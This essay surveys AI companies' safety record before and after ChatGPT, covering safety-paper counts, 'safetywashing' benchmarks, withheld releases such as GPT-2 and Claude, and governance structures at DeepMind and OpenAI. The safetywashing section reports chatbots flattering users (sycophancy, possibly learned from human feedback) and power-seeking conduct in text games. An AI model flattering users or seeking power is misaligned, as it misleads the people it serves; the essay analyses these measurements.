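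Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) saw no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research when they tried to classify companies' work for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their report, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, described RLHF as a technique that began as safety research but also makes systems respond more helpfully.

One sensible test for counting RLHF as safety research is whether a company with no interest in safety would have funded it at the time. In 2017 such a company probably wouldn't have, at least not to improve chatbots, because there was no chatbot business yet, but by late 2022 it gladly would have. The 2017 paper is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI and DeepMind were concerned about safety than InstructGPT is that OpenAI was, even though InstructGPT did far more to make a real product safer.

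### People and money

The author lists give a rough idea of how many people did this work. The paper by Bai and colleagues lists more than 25 authors, and Anthropic had about 40 staff in 2022. Counting all of them as safety researchers would mean that well over half the company worked on safety, but most would count as product developers if training a helpful assistant is product development.

InstructGPT had 20 authors, two of whom had already left OpenAI. DeepMind's safety researchers are harder to count, since Legg's group was for staff interested in AGI and its size can't be used as the number of safety researchers.

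The same people worked on several of the main safety papers. Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, the 2017 paper on human preferences, the debate paper and InstructGPT. Jan Leike worked on the gridworlds and human preferences papers at DeepMind, then jointly led the InstructGPT team at OpenAI. Amodei co-wrote three of these papers before he left to found Anthropic. The field was so small that a few resignations could take away much of a company's experience.

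An exact headcount would not show how much the safety staff could change. Some critics think that safety researchers at a company that keeps building larger models have a largely ceremonial role, and that the company benefits by attracting idealistic recruits and avoiding stricter rules. Others answer that insiders at least know what the company is building, can influence their colleagues, and can blow the whistle if something goes badly wrong, which can be true even of a team whose role is largely ceremonial.

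Authority and training matter as well as the number of staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies' day-to-day practice, found that many practitioners reported limited access to expertise and training. It recommended giving them explicit decision-making authority so that their concerns would influence products.

Even less is known about spending on safety than about staffing. A company's safety budget would have to include a share of its computing costs, which is hard to separate out because the same computers may both train a model and test whether it is safe. Unusually, OpenAI named a share in July 2023, when it promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

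### Safety papers as a share of output

Papers are easier to count than people, but the result depends heavily on which ones qualify.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) found that most AI firms did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal side of AI. Leading firms published significantly less of it than leading universities. A company's published principles on fairness or privacy are therefore weak evidence that it did much research on those topics.

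*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, a period that includes years before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used an OpenAI model to identify papers on safety and reliability. When several institutions shared a paper, they credited each according to its share of the authors. By this count, 255 of 1,527 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, about one in six, were on safety or reliability. At six leading American universities, the figure was about one in eight.

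The one-in-six figure uses a broad definition of safety that includes privacy, testing, and training models to be helpful, so it counts a good deal of product work. The average also mostly reflects Google, which published 969 of the papers (the study combines Google's research with DeepMind's). OpenAI published 64 and Anthropic 62.

A single omission can matter a lot at that scale. The study's data include only an early version of the InstructGPT paper, with no citations recorded. The full paper had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI papers in the study combined.

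Strauss and colleagues report that after ChatGPT, company research on alignment and on testing models accelerated, while attention to bias declined so much that they thought only academics were still studying it. Subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medical use or finance accounted for just 4% of company papers. They blame commercial incentives, and also a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the danger and so neglects what happens when people use it. A reader who fears extinction could conclude from the same figures that the companies have their priorities right.

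AI companies seem to have published fewer papers in total in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding research for competitive reasons. If a company withholds capability research but keeps publishing safety research, the safety share of its papers rises even if it does no more safety work.

Delaney and colleagues used a much narrower definition, covering only technical research that could make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They found 80 such papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving human feedback. Another 19 were about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Only one was about building small deceptive models to study, and none was about how to contain a system that its own developer doesn't trust.

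Without the papers on human feedback, the three companies' total over a little more than two and a half years drops from 80 to 49. Excluding all 31 is probably too strict, because some dealt with the unsolved problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. The count also leaves out research the companies chose not to publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may withhold safety research because it would help a competitor or show attackers how to get around a safeguard.

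### Safetywashing

Mixed motives also affect how a company reports its results. *Safetywashing*, whose lead authors worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, defines the term as presenting a technique as safety research when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves everything else. A company can do this without intending to deceive anyone.

The researchers measured how closely safety scores follow general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then checked whether a safety test ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100% means exactly the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

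For comparison, American students' maths scores on two college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
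| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotyping | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | -49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | -66.8% |

A company can therefore improve its results on several "safety" tests just by training a larger model. *Safetywashing* cites the example of Google DeepMind, which reported progress on one part of a bias test. That part mostly tracks capability, and the test's creators had presented it as a comparison, not as a measure of bias. Research on supervising advanced systems, the problem that debate was supposed to solve, has the same weakness because researchers often measure progress with tests such as QuALITY.

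A safety test on which more capable models do better anyway can still show whether a particular technique works, even when it is useless for comparing the safety of different companies' models. One of OpenAI's main claims for InstructGPT was that it gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a test of this kind, about twice as often as GPT-3. OpenAI was comparing models with the same design, and it had made the improved one by adding human feedback, not simply by training a bigger model. *Safetywashing* accepts a version of this argument for calibration, which means how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

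A broader reply is that safety work that also makes a model more useful is more likely to reach users, since a company sacrifices something when it adopts a method that makes its product worse. On this view, a correlation with capability is sometimes a sign of success. But outsiders can learn almost nothing from such work about whether the company cares about safety, because a careless company would do it too.

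More capable models did worse on sycophancy, and human feedback may be part of the reason. Strauss and colleagues cite Anthropic research which found that people, and reward models that learn from them, sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. So the method that made chatbots more polite and less toxic can also teach them to flatter. Users may like the flattery, so a company that worked on this problem might make its product less popular. Strauss and colleagues also ran a keyword search for sycophancy, persuasion, addictive design and reward hacking, and found the equivalent of six company papers in just over five years.

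## Systems delayed or withheld, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wholly or partly withheld a language model from the public, citing safety. Withholding a model is a harder test of a company's commitment to safety than publishing safety papers, because a company can publish papers and still release everything it builds.

Only a release given up for the sake of safety counts as restraint here. Four other things look much the same from outside:

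- An unfinished product: the company gives nothing up by waiting, because the system isn't good enough yet.
- Fear of bad publicity: the company is protecting its name, and would go ahead if it expected no embarrassment.
- Trade secrecy: the company doesn't want rivals to copy its work.
- A shortage of computing power: the company can't run the system for many users.

A company can have several of these reasons for withholding a system at once. Its reason for later releasing the system can help show which ones mattered. A company that fears harm should release a system when it learns that the danger is smaller than it thought, or when it has better safeguards. If it releases the system because a rival has released one, the danger may be just as large as before.

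### GPT-2

On 14 February, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. The company also published a technical paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. These dangers were much less severe than the extinction that OpenAI's founders had discussed by email.

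Seven people signed the post, including Ilya Sutskever, who had told his co-founders in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open. Three others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. The signatories called the decision an experiment and wrote that they were not sure it was right. They knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

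OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May 2019 and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November (Synced, 2019). OpenAI later described this as a staged release that began in February, but in its February post it had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a change of position in May.

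#### What OpenAI learned

The idea was to release a small model, watch what people did with it, and study the larger ones in private before deciding on the next step. OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models. Two of them produced results that bore directly on the danger:

- Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news articles. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from the New York Times, according to OpenAI. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would.
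- A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. It made versions for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism.

The Cornell group also scored each model's credibility out of ten. The score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million model to 6.72 for the 774-million one, but only to 6.91 for the largest model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's program for detecting GPT-2's writing was right about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on.

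OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that people there discussed misusing the model, but found no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. Most of these people understood little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the researchers attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement. OpenAI's warning may therefore have drawn the attention of some of the people the company was worried about.

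The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that the full model was safe. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't observe governments or skilled criminals. A small model may also go unused because it writes badly, in which case its record is little help in predicting whether a larger one would be misused.

Withholding GPT-2 became less useful as others built similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. That month two researchers published a copy of GPT-2, partly to show that they could. By November other developers had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release, so the last few months of delay served more as practice for releasing dangerous systems than as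 protection against GPT-2.

Some other developers copied the approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own news-writing model, GROVER, in stages. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

#### A publicity stunt?

Some critics thought OpenAI was after attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of news coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's post showcased impressive passages that its staff had chosen by hand, and the section on release strategy ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discussed the accusation of hype, though its author, a former OpenAI intern, was shocked by how well the model wrote.

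EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. That criticism was fair in February, because OpenAI's post listed possible abuses without measuring how much easier GPT-2 would make them. The closest it came to a demonstration was a version of the model that wrote Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

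In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, questioned the fanfare, and Clark replied that the field needed precedents. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* also defended withholding the model, arguing that AI research would be sustainable only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was probably sincere, though the company probably enjoyed the attention too. A publicity stunt would have required only the announcement, but OpenAI spent nine months monitoring forums and negotiating legal agreements with outside researchers, then published findings that made its first warning look exaggerated. It also released the full model, which a company guarding a trade secret would not have done.

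OpenAI sacrificed little, however. It had no product to sell in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, in the middle of the staged release. OpenAI also chose its partners and judged the results itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because outside testers might otherwise worry about losing access if they published something unflattering.

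### GPT-3

OpenAI never made the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, available for download. From June 2020, customers used the model through an application programming interface (API), which let them send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation. Until November 2021, they had to join a waiting list first. OpenAI prohibited uses such as harassment and spam, and reviewed the applications customers built before they went live.

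A developer that offers a model only through an API can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or quickly add a filter, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI gave this control as one of its reasons for using an API. It also said that selling access would pay for its research, and that the model was too large for most customers to run themselves.

The second and third reasons would have been enough. A company with no interest in safety would also keep its most valuable software on its own machines and charge for each use. Microsoft also got much closer access than anyone else, with an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. Benjamin Mann, a lead author of the GPT-3 paper, recalled in the interview *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* giving demonstrations that helped OpenAI secure Microsoft's investment, and moving GPT-3 onto Microsoft's systems.

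OpenAI's own staff had warned about this kind of product. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues wrote that someone would eventually have a reason to build a public API for producing text at scale, and that an easy interface would help unskilled people misuse the technology. They called this "a substantial threat". OpenAI launched its own API seven months later. Its monitoring addressed that warning, but the company seems to have had little experience of such work. In Heuristica's *Building Anthropic*, a transcript of a conversation among Anthropic's founders, one founder remembers a colleague asking, after GPT-3, whether OpenAI had heard of "trust and safety", the standard name for policing abuse on an online service.

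The vetting and the waiting list count as a little restraint, since OpenAI probably lost some customers because of them. Keeping the model on its own computers was also the company's business plan, so it doesn't count as restraint.

### Google's LaMDA

Google had a working chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT. Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started it as a side project, and the company described it in a research paper in early 2020 under the name Meena. The fullest account of what happened next is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

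Meena's developers wanted a limited release like GPT-2's. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind most modern language models, then joined De Freitas. They gave the chatbot more data and computing power, and the team renamed it LaMDA. The public could not try LaMDA when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations with it at the company's annual conference in May 2021, in which it answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

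The two researchers also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Google ran experiments but would not approve a public demonstration. Pichai asked the pair to stay, without promising a release, but they left in late 2021 and founded Character. The company's chatbots reached the public in 2022.

People have explained Google's caution in several ways:

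- Safety and fairness. Google's leaders gave this reason internally in at least one case, well before ChatGPT, when they had no need to impress regulators with it.
- An unfinished product. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. Testers of tools built on LaMDA found that these sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist.
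- Reputation. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler. Google had also had a public row in late 2020, when the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru said it had fired her over a paper on the risks of such models. Google denied firing her.
- Money. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company earned in 2022. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared for this business as well as for Google's reputation.

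Reputation and safety are hard to separate, because a chatbot that praises Hitler is bad for both users and Google. In one case, though, Google seems to have been more worried about publicity. According to the engineer Blake Lemoine, the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claims that it was sentient caused controversy internally. Lemoine is not a neutral witness, since Google fired him that year after he made those claims in public. But Google said his concerns had no merit, so in its view the controversy hadn't revealed any new danger.

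In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Google began letting people in the United States sign up for AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few narrow uses of LaMDA, according to EncycloReader. Cautious engineers might well start this way, with small tasks and a limited audience.

After ChatGPT, Google decided to release a chatbot to testers even if it wasn't perfect, citing the excitement about the technology. This suggests that its earlier refusals depended partly on the lack of a serious rival. The safety concern may still have been sincere, since a company can care about a risk and yet accept more of it when waiting would put it at a disadvantage. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, was still telling staff that bias, toxicity and invented answers were a particular problem for a search company, Gizmodo reported.

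### Anthropic's Claude

Anthropic finished training its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, according to *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, Perrigo's profile for TIME. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decided to keep testing it internally because he was afraid of setting off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

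Anthropic gave a slightly different account in an essay on its views about safety, written around the time of the release. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it commercially. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. Anthropic reasoned that showing a more capable system than anyone had seen would encourage others to catch up, whereas releasing one when similar systems were already public would add little pressure.

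Anthropic's stated reason is closer than the other companies' to the long-term fear in the founders' emails. OpenAI had worried about what people would do with GPT-2, and Google about what its chatbot would say to users. Anthropic worried about how competitors would react, even if Claude itself was harmless.

Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. Similarly, an AI company may gain by releasing first even if every company would be safer with a slower pace. One company can't solve this problem by holding back, because the benefit lasts only until another company releases. On a podcast in early 2026, reported by NDTV, Amodei said that Anthropic waited until another company had started the race, and that the world "probably" gained a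 few months.

Even that gain is uncertain. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer and it had caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, the race would have started roughly three months earlier. But Anthropic was little known and might not have attracted the same attention. Some people in the field have also speculated that OpenAI's staff heard about Claude anyway, in which case keeping it from the public may have done less to slow OpenAI. And although Anthropic withheld Claude, it had published its method for training a helpful and harmless assistant in April 2022.

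The cost is equally hard to determine. Perrigo wrote that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Neither gave a calculation, and Anthropic could not have known in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be. A company of about 50 people would also have struggled to serve a huge audience, so a shortage of staff and computing power may have made waiting easier. Anthropic had also just raised $580 million, so it didn't urgently need revenue.

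All these accounts come from Anthropic's own leaders, who gave them after ChatGPT had made the decision look generous. The delay also helped the company's reputation, because many people concerned about AI safety saw it as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and fame. That reputation was useful to Anthropic because it recruited from the same group. Amodei said only that he suspected the delay was the right thing to do, and that it was "not totally clear-cut".

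Anthropic had a working system and needed investors, but it gave up the chance to release first. Trade secrecy does not explain this decision well, because the company was publishing its methods. If its leaders have described their reasons accurately, this is the best example of restraint before ChatGPT, although the sacrifice turned out to be larger than they could have expected.

### Releases that went ahead

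Other companies chose to release their systems in 2022. In August Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a website open to anyone in the United States. Meta warned that the bot might say false or offensive things, and asked users to report bad answers so that its researchers could improve it. Within days journalists had got the bot to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories, but Meta left it online.

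On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science meant to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists found that it invented references and wrote fluent nonsense, including a history of bears in space. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days but left the model available for researchers to download. Yann LeCun complained that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. ChatGPT came out less than two weeks after Meta took the demonstration down.

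Stability AI, a London start-up, went furthest by releasing Stable Diffusion in August 2022 for anyone to download and run on a home computer. The system makes pictures from written descriptions. Its licence banned harmful uses and the software included a filter for sexual images, but users could switch the filter off. OpenAI had kept its own picture generator, DALL-E 2, behind a waiting list since April, and dropped the list five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. The timing alone doesn't prove that competition was the reason.

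A company can release a model without being careless. Supporters of open release argue that outsiders can find flaws only in systems they can examine, and that a few companies should not control the technology. This argument fits Meta's approach to BlenderBot 3 fairly well. Galactica is harder to defend this way, because Meta presented it as a tool for scientists before finding out how often it misled them.

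These releases are some evidence that other companies' caution was a choice. Meta, like Google, was a large public company with plenty of critics, and it still released an unreliable chatbot to the public. Google could have done the same, although it had a search business to protect and Meta didn't.

### The cases compared

| System | Stated reason | Main rival explanation | Estimated cost to the company | Judgement |
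|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full model delayed nine months, 2019) | Fake news, impersonation, spam and abuse | Publicity | Low: no product to sell, and Microsoft invested during the delay | Restraint, probably sincere but cheap |
| GPT-3 (access through an API, from 2020) | Control over misuse, as well as revenue and the model's size | An ordinary software business | Probably negative overall, since OpenAI sold access; vetting may have lost some customers | Mostly business, with some restraint in the vetting |
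| Meena and LaMDA (no general release, 2020 to 2022) | Safety and fairness; not yet a reliable product | Fear for Google's reputation and search advertising | High in hindsight: two leading researchers and the chance to be first | Mixed: a real safety concern that suited Google's business |
| Claude (delayed from mid-2022 to March 2023) | Fear of starting a race; time for safety research | Too few staff and computers for a mass product; reputation | Possibly billions of dollars, but nobody has published a calculation | The strongest case of restraint, though it rests on Anthropic's own account |
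| Galactica (demonstration withdrawn after three days, November 2022) | Response to users' feedback | Embarrassment | Low: a free demonstration | A retreat after release, not restraint |

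## Company structures meant to protect safety

Management at Google decided to keep LaMDA from the public, and management at Anthropic decided to hold back Claude. Each could reverse its decision once a rival acted. Binding governance takes away some of that choice through a rule or body that can stop management when safety and profit conflict. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began to build such governance before ChatGPT's release.

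A structural safeguard is of little use if only the chief executive can invoke it. Whoever can invoke it also needs to know what is happening inside the company and be able to uphold the decision when staff and investors object. The directors of a frontier developer are publicly known to have used such a power against their chief executive only once, at OpenAI in November 2023, and their decision was reversed after a few days.

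### DeepMind's ethics board

Google agreed to set up an AI ethics board as part of its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. The idea probably came from DeepMind, since a buyer has little reason to volunteer one. Google did not announce the board's members or powers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it could halt a project or only give advice that executives were free to ignore.

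*The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis, describes a meeting of the safety board at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. In a passage quoted by a LessWrong review titled *Book review*, Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans, then used what they had heard "to double-cross" Hassabis by backing OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best AI developers in a single team, and the creation of a second lab ended that plan.

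Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works, so the story probably favours Hassabis. Musk, who repeatedly expressed alarm about DeepMind in emails from early 2016, would presumably answer that what he heard justified a second lab. Either way, the episode shows that such a board is hard to staff, because outsiders who understand the technology may become competitors and insiders work for the company they are supposed to restrain.

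DeepMind's managers also wanted legal independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report on their negotiations with Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

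A board of Google executives can catch mistakes that nobody at the company wants, but it can't do much to protect DeepMind's safety policy from Google, because its members answer to the people whose profits would be at stake. DeepMind depended on Google's money, so it was in a weak position to insist on more. The attempt is some evidence that DeepMind's managers wanted limits on Google long before ChatGPT, although they may also have wanted independence for ordinary reasons, such as control over their budgets and research.

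DeepMind had no legal barrier protecting its autonomy, which seems to have rested largely on Hassabis's standing within Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in California, took charge without the separate title of DeepMind chief executive. A Google spokesperson described Hassabis's new job as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers, who asked not to be named, told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Kavukcuoglu said that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed. He may well mean it, but a policy that depends on one person's influence can lose its protection when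 that person leaves the post.

### OpenAI's Charter

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's most unusual promise was to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race in which nobody had time for adequate safety precautions.

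The reasoning is sound but incomplete. When two labs are both close to AGI, each has a reason to skip tests, because a month of testing could lose it the race. If one drops out and lends its staff and computers to the other, the leader can slow down without losing. A lab may also find it easier to keep a promise it made in advance than to decide to drop out while it is competing.

But only OpenAI could decide that the conditions held. It would have to judge that a rival was ahead, was close to AGI, and had good enough values. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and no rival or member of the public had an obvious way to enforce the promise. The founders' emails also suggest they were inclined to think badly of their competitors.

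The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. So the company planned to compete hard for years, raise large sums on its progress, and then stop competing when AGI was close. Its investors and staff would have had strong reasons to find fault with any rival it proposed to help.

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. Since 2023 it has competed closely with Anthropic, which seems the most obvious candidate for its help because former OpenAI staff founded it in the name of safety. This competition doesn't break the promise, because OpenAI never conceded that Anthropic was ahead and close to AGI. Conditions this loose make the promise very hard to break, so it binds the company very little.

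### Capped profits and Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by its non-profit and capped investors' earnings from it. Any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay published a few months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI said it set the cap so that it would not have an incentive to capture value "without bound" and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

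An ordinary shareholder gains from every extra dollar of profit and can lose no more than the price of the shares. This makes a gamble with a small chance of an enormous fortune attractive, even when the harm to everyone else would be just as large. A cap on returns makes the gamble less tempting because the investor gains nothing above the cap. It also applies automatically, so nobody needs the courage to invoke it. However, the cap has no effect until returns reach the limit, and a company that has yet to make a profit is far from that point. Whoever controls the company may also be able to remove the cap.

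Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI said the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean changing its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft instead. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who tracked the wording on OpenAI's website, describes a further clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened.

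The clause served a safety purpose by keeping Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from having a claim on the most dangerous system OpenAI might ever build. It also gave OpenAI bargaining power, since OpenAI could in theory cut Microsoft off by declaring that it had built AGI. According to Willison, the clause appeared to lapse on 27 April 2026. The board had not declared AGI by then.

The terms changed most when OpenAI needed more money. In 2023, after OpenAI had built a product, Microsoft invested $10 billion and received a larger financial interest in the company and its future revenue.

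David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, criticised that deal as an expert witness for Musk in the 2026 trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his opinion that the non-profit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Schizer made a similar criticism of OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts. OpenAI's lawyer put the non-profit's stake at about $200 billion and asked whether it could not afford any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more. Their exchange did not address whether the non-profit could still stop a dangerous release, which depends on more than money.

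### The board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's board formally had unusually strong powers. It governed a charity, so its duty was to the mission rather than to shareholders. It could also dismiss the chief executive, as it did with Sam Altman in November 2023.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had sat on the board since 2018, explained the decision in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played at the trial. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about the non-profit structure when she joined, but it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that the directors' concerns about Altman included resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. She also described repeated crises caused by his behaviour and a toxic culture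 in which others copied his dishonesty.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive after Altman's dismissal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that he told different people opposite things, set executives against each other and undermined her in her job. But her concern was with how he managed people, and she wanted him to stay. She pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully and feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

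McCauley, Murati and the memo in which Ilya Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying all point to concerns about honesty, more than fear of a dangerous new system, as the cause of Altman's dismissal. Safety was involved less directly, because a board can't judge whether a model is safe to release if it can't believe what the chief executive says about it. McCauley testified that people increasingly doubted whether the board was really overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

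Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. In answer to a hypothetical question, Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The trial ended without a finding on whether the allegation was true.

The board reversed its decision within days. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned, and McCauley left the board along with Helen Toner, who had also voted to remove him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned because their replacements did not have the same kind of safety experience.

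The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman. But most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff and its access to Microsoft's computers, and the board controlled neither. If the directors had refused to reinstate him, they might have been left governing a nonprofit with few staff and little computing power.

People who favour this kind of structure can argue that the directors handled it badly, and that more of the staff might have supported them if they had explained themselves more fully or acted over a specific danger that employees could see. Murati's request for reasons gives some support to this argument. But the danger of an unreleased model is harder to demonstrate than a manager's dishonesty, and employees with valuable shares have a reason to doubt it. The 2023 crisis didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous release, but it makes stopping one look less likely.

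### From the Charter to "Our principles"

OpenAI reorganised again in 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, but it no longer had sole control by the time of the dispute described in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). If its stake was worth $200 billion and the company $852 billion, the non-profit owned a little under a quarter of the company.

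Removing the cap was the clearest loss for safety in this history, at least by OpenAI's own earlier reasoning. In early 2023 the company had presented the cap as protection against the temptation to release something catastrophic. By 2025 OpenAI was a much larger business with more capable models, so the temptation was greater. The change also shows that an automatic limit gives little protection if the company can repeal it when investors want better terms.

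OpenAI also shortened its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions in the non-profit's annual filings and finds that the 2024 version was cut to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the loss of the word "safely" to the conversion into a for-profit company.

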